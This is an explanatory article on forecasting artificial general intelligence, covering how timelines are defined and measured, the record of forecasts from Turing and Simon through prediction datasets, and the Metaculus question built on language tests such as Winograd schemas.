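# Estimating the Time Left Until Artificial General Intelligence: Milestones, Methods and Their Record

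## What is being forecast, and what goes into an estimate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build it, and investors, governments and people choosing careers want to know how soon one might succeed. A timeline is a forecast of when a specified AI capability will exist. Researchers have made timelines for something like AGI since the 1950s.

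People were forecasting artificial general intelligence before it had that name. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors at Google DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001.

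Most current forecasts concern large language models and the systems that developers build around them. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by having it predict the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Predicting the next word in a chemistry textbook well takes chemistry as well as grammar. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems, and they often connect it to tools such as a web browser. Models have improved with more text and computation, and the improvement has been regular enough for researchers to write formulas ("scaling laws") relating a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its successor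 GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. These scores come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked. The two models differed in more than scale. Researchers also can't tell from a falling prediction error which abilities will come next, since some have been absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

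Whether such a model is already "general" depends on the definition. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that AGI arrived with the first language models because users could ask them for almost anything, even though the models were barely articulate. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman at arithmetic but not general. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, does not consider today's systems AGI because they need most of the internet to learn what they know, and he expects a general intelligence to learn more from far less. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether breadth is enough and, if not, how much skill to require.

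General capability, in any of these senses, concerns what a system can do, so a forecast of it cannot answer whether the system will be conscious. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now use "AGI" to ask whether a machine has a soul, which is a different question. Burnell and colleagues also exclude mechanism, measuring what a system accomplishes regardless of how it does so.

### From an idea to an event

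To date the arrival of "a mind that shows general capability", a forecaster must first describe what an observer would see when it arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. Two months later Elon Musk announced that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the human level, was here. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that there was still no car able to drive itself in all conditions. El Cronista reported the exchange in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. Musk was referring to a claimed mathematical proof and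 LeCun to driving and robots, so each could accept the other's facts without changing his own conclusion.

Written definitions of AGI still leave room for disagreement. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Caporal, *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*). That leaves open which humans, how much counts as "most", and whether a system must do the work or merely be able to. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It was supported under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a ladder of capability levels,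 a psychological profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact pattern deserves little weight, but it is hard to dispute that the same system can meet one definition and fail another.

Some people conclude that the term is useless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in 2025, according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*. The philosopher Toby Ord defends it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) by comparing it to a cloud that hikers are climbing towards. They can't say which step took them into it, but "inside the cloud" was a useful concept when they planned the route. Ord adds that the concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer,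 and that this was already happening by 2026. That seems right, and it means that forecasters now need a more precisely defined event than they did twenty years ago, when AGI was far off under almost any definition.

Forecasters usually rely on milestones, which are checkable achievements, such as passing a language test or proving a theorem, that they treat as signs of how far away general capability is. Milestones make it possible to score forecasts, but a system may reach one and turn out to be much less general than forecasters had assumed it would need to be.

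### Target, yardstick and rate

Every estimate of the time left requires choosing a target, a way to measure the distance to it, and an assumed rate of progress, whether or not the forecaster states these choices.

Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its spread into common products and from its measurable effects on the economy. A forecast could target any of these, so a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The gap between existence and effect can be long, as with electrification, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. It could be much shorter for software, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Even when forecasters all mean capability, the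 wording of the definition matters a great deal. In surveys of AI researchers, two definitions that sound nearly alike have produced median dates decades apart.

Progress toward AGI can be measured by test scores, the amount of computation that goes into a model, the length of the tasks it can complete, or an expert's sense of what is missing. Burnell and colleagues propose one of the more careful measures. They list ten mental faculties, among them perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then place the system within the human range on each faculty. Changing the threshold from the median on all ten faculties to the 99th percentile makes the forecast date later, even if forecasters' views about AI stay the same. Their published profiles are of hypothetical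 systems, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including learning and attention.

Small decisions about how to measure can matter as much as the choice of which faculties to measure. ARC Prize, which makes puzzle-like tests of learning, ran GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test in two ways. Astra scored 62.7% with the software ARC Prize uses for every company's models and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to the AGI Society. A forecaster plotting progress on that test has to choose which score to treat as the current level.

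The rate turns distance into time. In the simplest case the arithmetic is

time left = (level required − level now) ÷ progress per year.

Take an invented example. A forecaster wants to know when AI will do a junior accountant's job, and uses a set of accountancy exams on which practising accountants score 90% and the best system scores 50%. Scores have been rising by 10 points a year, so the gap of 40 points closes in four years. At 20 points a year it closes in two. Many quantities in AI grow by doubling, and for those the formula becomes

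time left = log₂(level required ÷ level now) × doubling time.

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which take five years if each doubling takes six months and ten years if each takes a year.

Both formulas assume that the past rate continues, but there are good reasons to think it could fall or rise. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the available stock of good public text written by people between 2026 and 2032, which could slow progress unless other data can replace it. However, AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If that share grows, and the extra work yields better systems rather than just maintaining the past pace, the rate will rise.

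### Test results and capability in real work

The formula in the accountancy example gives the date on which a system matches accountants on exams, but the forecaster wanted to know when a system could do an accountant's job. Adjusting the rate can't fix this mismatch. The job includes noticing that a client has left out a document, asking for it, and remembering next month what the client said.

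Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, share this weakness and have others. One is saturation, when the best systems score so high on a test that it no longer measures progress. Human experts score around 90% on MMLU, and after GPT-4 many leading models scored in the high 80s, too close together for the test to separate them well. Another is contamination, when test questions appear in the training text. GPT-4 could guess a deleted answer option on MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of the questions were in its training data. Even a test without these problems may measure something narrower than its name implies. ARC Prize, which makes ARC-AGI-3, warns against treating a perfect score on it as proof of AGI.

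The uneven abilities of AI systems also make AGI harder to forecast. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can carry out tasks on an ordinary computer. A person who could solve the mathematics problems could nearly always do the computer tasks too. Sarma and colleagues conclude that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very near to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%.

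Workplace trials come closer to measuring how useful AI is in real work, and their results have been mixed. GPT-4 helped consultants at Boston Consulting Group complete more tasks, and do them better, when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but it made their work substantially worse on tasks outside that range. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Both trials used models that later ones have far surpassed, so neither shows what AI can do for a programmer today. The METR result is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how useful AI is, including those of experts.

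Tests are still useful. Burnell and colleagues regard them as a complement to trials in the setting where people will use the system, since tests help to explain failures and trials help to predict economic effects. The abilities that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considers still missing are mostly unlike exam subjects. They include learning from new experience after training, memory over long tasks, and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

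### Dates as probabilities

A forecaster who is unsure about the target, the yardstick or the rate should give a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each period, rather than a single year. Here is an invented example, as it might stand at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
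| 2029 | 12% | 37% |
| 2030 | 9% | 46% |
| 2031 | 7% | 53% |
| 2032–2035 | 18% | 71% |
| 2036–2040 | 10% | 81% |
| 2041–2050 | 9% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The longer periods have larger totals only because they contain several years. The median is 2031, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, because the running total passes 50% then. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2050, leaving out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability. The median is later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of late dates, whereas AGI cannot arrive before the present.

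Suppose a newspaper prints "Expert predicts AGI in 2028". The expert considers 2028 the most likely year, but also thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. A year later, another reporter asks for the median, hears "2031", and writes that the expert has pushed AGI back by three years, even though none of the numbers in the table have changed.

Something similar happened in January 2026, when the Guardian reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline, in a story that also ran as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. His own group, the AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian and other papers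 had compared an old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. Those settings were his colleague Eli Lifland's, not Kokotajlo's. The group admitted that it had not given its old medians or its new mode much prominence. Subtracting a mode from a median was the wrong way to measure the delay, but Kokotajlo's timeline had lengthened. His median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 in nine months.

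Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks resembles the invented one. Ord reproduces it in his essay for Forethought. The mode is 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, the median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood the distribution would take it to mean that Kokotajlo has no idea when such AI will arrive. He concedes that this slightly understates how informative the forecast is, but considers it a better summary than "four years".

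A narrow timeline puts most of its probability in a window of a few years, while a wide one spreads it over decades. Width is separate from length, so a forecaster nearly certain of 2060 would have a long, narrow timeline. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a short, narrow one in early 2025, when he wrote that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Ord's own timeline is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. It is wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He gave the podcaster Robert Wiblin the same median in July 2026.

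Ord argues that nearly everyone's timeline should be wide, because well-informed people disagree and a narrow timeline requires near-certainty that most of them are wrong. Someone inside a leading laboratory could in principle justify a narrower timeline by citing results the others have not seen. But no forecaster has a record of dating AGI correctly, because it has not arrived by any agreed standard, and a narrow timeline requires confidence about target, yardstick and rate all at once. In the accountancy example, doubt about the rate alone, between 5 and 20 points a year, spreads the answer from two years to eight, and doubt about whether the exams resemble the job adds further uncertainty.

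## The first forecasts: theorem proving and conversation programs, 1950 to 1973

The record of dated forecasts begins, for most purposes, with the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage of about 10⁹ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right half the time, so he was predicting a machine that often fools people in short conversations, not one that nobody can tell from a person.

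Turing based his storage figure on rough estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end and supposed that most of this capacity held visual impressions, so 10⁹ seemed enough for conversation. Machines of 1950 could already have stored 10⁷, and their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining task was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working every day for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits if they discarded nothing.

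Turing was about right on storage. An ordinary home computer in 2000 had 128 megabytes of memory, which holds 1.07 × 10⁹ binary digits. But no program of that year came close to his standard in open conversation. He could estimate when machines would have enough storage, but he had no comparable way to measure how hard the program would be to write. He saw this difficulty and, wanting something quicker than sixty programmers, suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, which is closer to how developers eventually produced programs that converse well. He also admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's essay, said that Turing intended it less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda".

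### The Logic Theorist

Within six years researchers had a working program on which to base forecasts. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, at the RAND Corporation and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote the Logic Theorist to find proofs in elementary logic. They tested it on theorems from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program stored a handful of axioms and worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove.

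1. It tried substitution, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into the target by replacing variables or rewriting a symbol by its definition. One axiom is (p or p) → p. Putting not-p for p gives (not-p or not-p) → not-p. *Principia* defines "a → b" as "not-a or b", so this is the same as (p → not-p) → not-p, which is theorem 2.01.
2. If substitution failed, it tried detachment. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form A → B and took A as a new problem.
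3. It also tried chaining. To prove A → C, it looked for a known A → B and took B → C as a new problem, or worked from the other end. The theorem p → p follows in this way from p → (p or p) and (p or p) → p.
4. It put the new problems on a list and started on them with substitution again, until it had a complete proof or ran out of time, memory or things to try.

These methods are heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing success. A program that generated every proof from the axioms in turn would eventually reach each theorem, but the number of proofs multiplies with every added step, and the computers of the time would not have got far. Newell, Shaw and Simon described the work in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957) as a case study in how it is possible to solve difficult problems at all.

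The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. *The Logic Theorist and its children* recounts that the program's creators listed it as a co-author of a paper on this proof, and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined the paper. The theorems were elementary, and Whitehead and Russell had already stated and proved them, so History of Information is too generous in crediting the program with proving theorems as well as a talented mathematician. By 1960 another program, using a systematic procedure without heuristics, had proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia* in a few minutes. The Logic Theorist's success was therefore weak evidence of how much of mathematical thinking its creators had captured.

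### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, used the early successes to make dated forecasts. Simon had delivered the paper on 14 November 1957 as a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their argument at length. They argued that computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure, but that most executive decisions are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for instance, is searching for words and has only a vague idea of what a good result would be. Simon and Newell believed that heuristic programs had opened up these problems to computers, and that in a "visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which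 the human mind has been applied".

They conceded that there were still very few successful examples. Besides the Logic Theorist, they cited a program that learned to tell a letter A from an O, one that played a fair game of checkers, one that designed small electric motors, and one at the University of Illinois that composed music. They predicted from these examples "and the speed with which research in this field is progressing" that four things would happen within ten years.

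| Prediction, due by late 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No agreed date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but people had posed it. Stronger candidates date from the 2020s |
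| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, because it depends on the critics. By the 1990s the composer David Cope had a program whose imitations of Bach impressed many listeners |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | It has not happened. Computer models became one kind of theory among several |

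Only the chess prediction has a clear outcome. It came true after forty years instead of ten, but a single case doesn't justify extending other forecasts of the period by the same factor of four. The chess result is also a poor guide to general capability. Deep Blue won with purpose-built chips that examined around 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess. Even a forecaster who had correctly predicted the 1997 win would have learned little from it about when a machine could draft the sick-leave policy.

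In an email exchange about the chess prediction, however, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He may have meant that they pointed researchers in the right directions, which is defensible for chess and mathematics, but they did not come true by the dates he gave.

### Blocks, and everything else

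Programs also seemed to be making progress with language. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum at MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning users' statements into questions. Some users confided in it, although it had no model of what they were talking about. Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, also at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a much more serious attempt at understanding language.

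SHRDLU simulated a table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, with an arm to move them. A user could ask it in typed English to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box. The program analysed the grammar, converted the description into a procedure that searched its list of objects, and worked out what "one" and "it" referred to. It then planned the moves, first clearing the top of a block if necessary. It could explain why it had moved something by checking its record of goals. A user could also define a "steeple" as a certain kind of stack and then tell the program to build one.

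SHRDLU could do all of this because it held a complete description of everything that could come up in the conversation. Each block on the table had little more than a size, a shape, a colour and a position. Winograd gave an example that requires wider knowledge, in which city councillors refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Here "they" means the councillors. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators, although the grammar is identical. Readers work out the meaning from what they know about councils, protests and permits. To handle such sentences in SHRDLU's way, programmers would have had to write out that knowledge by hand for every topic, and having done it for blocks made it no easier to do for councils. A test made up of sentences about blocks would have made SHRDLU look nearly finished. Winograd later gave up the approach and became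 one of its critics.

The forecasts of these years were bolder than Turing's. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years, by 1985, machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The shortest forecast appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so Simon's forecast, which he published in his own book, is a better example of the period's optimism.

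### The tree and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the reasoning behind such dates in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for RAND in 1965, and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He looked at translation, problem solving, game playing and pattern recognition, and found that quick success on simple cases was followed by much slower progress in each. Researchers had taken the early success as a sign that they were on the way to their goal. Dreyfus compared this to a man who climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the moon. He also doubted the programs because he thought people do not solve problems by working through lists of possibilities. A good chess player, for example, notices that one part of the board matters and looks there.

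Some of the replies were personal. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long memo accusing Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticised. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, an MIT program, and AI researchers greatly enjoyed his defeat because he had written dismissively about computer chess. He answered that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had never claimed that a program could not beat him.

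A more serious reply is that the comparison assumes what Dreyfus needed to prove. We know a climber can't reach the moon because we know roughly how far away it is and how tall trees grow. In 1965 nobody knew how far away machine intelligence was or how far the existing methods could go. Chess supports this reply, since programs in the 1950s started by searching through possible moves, and the same method beat Kasparov once machines were faster and programs were better at judging positions. Dreyfus had no way to estimate when the goal would be reached, but part of his objection still holds. An early success can't supply a date either, because the goal could still be ten years away, a hundred years away or out of reach by that method.

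In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI research that gave a more specific reason for the slowdown. The council had commissioned it from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain, but he was scathing about the attempt to build general-purpose robots and problem solvers. He blamed its failures largely on the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, it faces 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten. A computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. By Lighthill's account, the steady growth in computing power that made Turing hopeful would bring very little progress on hard problems unless researchers also found much better ways to narrow the search.

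John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was on ways to limit it. That is fair, and the Logic Theorist, for example, used heuristics for this purpose. But researchers were still making forecasts as though the problem would soon be solved. Lighthill described letters from respected scientists who thought an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000. After his report, British support for AI research shrank to a few universities.

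Researchers as a group were more cautious than these letters suggest. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, surveyed 63 of them, and their median estimate was that human-level AI was fifty years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the true median could have been somewhat earlier. Even so, many respondents clearly did not share Simon's expectations.

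### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to replace such anecdotes with a count. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median of a group's predictions. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Small differences in wording could change the result by decades, with "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" perhaps recorded as dates fifty years apart.

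The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years or more. The most common prediction was that AGI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 it attributes to non-experts (39%). A date about twenty years away is near enough to make the work sound important, but nobody will check it soon. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that experts are likely to forecast AGI poorly, because experts judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts the arrival of AGI gets that feedback.

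The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, pointed out in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* that the public dataset has no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached the prediction, in which 62 entries read "expert authority". Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the comparison by occupation.

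| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although the numbers in each are small. That doesn't show that the AGI researchers know more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and AI Impacts finds it hard to separate this effect from real expertise. Armstrong's later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, closely examines five predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Dreyfus's criticism, and concludes that experts tend to be overconfident. Those case studies do not depend on the mislabelled column.

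Another of the 2012 arguments fails for a subtler reason. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and their time spans were much like those in the whole set, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. But by any given year, the predictions that have failed are mostly the short ones. Suppose that people in 1990 and again in 2000 predicted AI in ten, twenty or thirty years, in equal numbers. By the end of 2010, the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1990 and the ten-year ones from 2000 have failed, but no thirty-year prediction has. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, although forecasters' habits stayed the same. If the two sets look the same, habits probably did change. AI Impacts instead compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them about equally far ahead, which is sounder evidence for some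 of the original suspicion.

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that people hope to live to see the technology. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that favourable predictions cluster at the latest date when they could come true within the predictor's lifetime, which Kelly calls the Maes–Garreau point in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had seen the pattern in forecasts of uploading human minds into computers, but nobody kept her data.

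The pattern does not appear in predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. With an assumed lifespan of 80 years, 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it. The predictor's age was also almost uncorrelated with the predicted time to AI (−0.017). The pattern could still hold for predictions of uploading, because uploading might save its forecasters from death.

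AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reworked the collection more thoroughly. It removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI, added some known omissions, and ended with 65 predictions. It replaced Armstrong's single date with the last year in which a statement implied that AI probably would not exist and the first year in which it implied that AI probably would. The medians were 2033 and 2037. The median prediction was thirty years ahead, and all six predictions from before 1980 were nearer than that. Six predictions drawn at random would all fall below the median with probability (½)⁶, or about 1.6%, so the early public forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

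These figures have limits. The comparison since 2000 rests on 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. The dataset can record only the year a person mentioned, so someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 is recorded under that year, though they may think it more likely than not by 2030. The group did not recheck Armstrong and Sotala's own findings against the edited data. The sample is also a small part of what people have said, since AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to have something exciting to report, and AI Impacts found that similar people answering surveys gave dates about a decade later.

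Forecasts that always put AGI the same number of years away also don't prove that forecasters are ignoring the evidence. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already, will consistently put the median about 23 years away, whether the year is 1960 or 2010. But that person can't claim to have learned anything from the Logic Theorist, SHRDLU or Deep Blue about how far away AGI is.

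## Language tests as a finish line: the Metaculus question on weakly general AI

In January 2020, Turing's conversation game and Winograd's pronoun puzzle became part of a public forecast. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the forecasting website Metaculus, asked the site's users when developers would announce an AI system that could pass four particular tests. About 1,800 people have answered. Unlike Simon, who defended his original dates decades later, they have kept revising their forecasts. Dated copies of the page therefore show how their expectations changed as AI systems passed one language test after another.

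### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can take part in Metaculus, which scores forecasters to encourage accuracy and regular updating, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Forecasters use sliders to spread probability over the possible dates and can change their forecasts at any time. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and averages them, giving the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. The community median is the median of the averaged distribution.

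These weights heavily favour recent forecasts. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 100 forecasts carry about 70% of the total weight and the newest 200 carry over 90%. The published median therefore mainly reflects the views of recent forecasters, not of everyone who has ever answered. Forecasters also won't learn their final score on this question until somebody builds the system.

### Four tests for one system

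The original wording is on Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must be able to:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as a collection called WinoGrande;
3. score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
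4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

Aguirre thought a typical college-educated person could easily do all of this. The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress in the game. Four separate programs sharing one interface would not qualify. Developers can settle the question with a demonstration or with a confident, credible statement that their system meets the conditions. If people disagree, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses vote. The question resolves to the day the developers first described the system in public, even if the verdict comes later.

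Language models reached the required mathematics score early. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics section, where 600 had been enough in 2016. The limit on training data is harder to meet. Developers rarely publish what they train on, and training data that covers much of the web very probably includes more than ten SAT papers. A system could therefore score far above the required mark and still fail the condition because of its training data.

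*Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult for programs that learn from their score, because a player must fetch keys and avoid traps for a long time before earning any points. By 2019, Go-Explore, a program from researchers at Uber, could clear the game's whole first level, but it needed billions of frames of play, while a hundred hours comes to fewer than 22 million. Go-Explore was also too specialized to answer exam questions. According to a summary by Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted in February 2026 that the game was the only one of the four conditions left. His count is generous, since it treats the Turing test as passed.

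### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In a well-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small," it refers to the suitcase. Readers get both right without noticing any ambiguity, because they know that an object has to be smaller than the suitcase it is packed in.

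Hector Levesque, a Canadian AI researcher, proposed these pairs as a test in 2011, and in 2012 he set out the details with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. He took the idea from Winograd's sentence about the councillors and the demonstrators. Levesque objected that programs could do well on the Turing test through trickery. Those in the Loebner contest changed the subject, made jokes and dodged questions, which had little to do with understanding. A program can't dodge a question with two possible answers, and no judge is needed to score it. The pairs also guard against shallow cues, because a program that always associates "trophy" with "fit" will get one sentence right and its twin wrong. The designers rejected sentences that were too easy, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", which can be solved just by knowing that pills don't get pregnant.

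Guessing the answer to a Winograd schema is right 50% of the time. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first score better than chance on the original 285 examples came in 2018 and was only 57.1%. A year later, a version of RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, reached 90.1%.

RoBERTa had learned to fill in words deleted from a very large body of text. To use such a model on a schema, researchers put each candidate in the pronoun's place ("because the trophy is too big", "because the suitcase is too big") and take the version the model scores higher. Researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa (trained it further on a particular kind of problem) using about 40,000 sentences that people were paid to write for WinoGrande. Nobody gave the model a description of trophies or suitcases, which SHRDLU's approach would have required.

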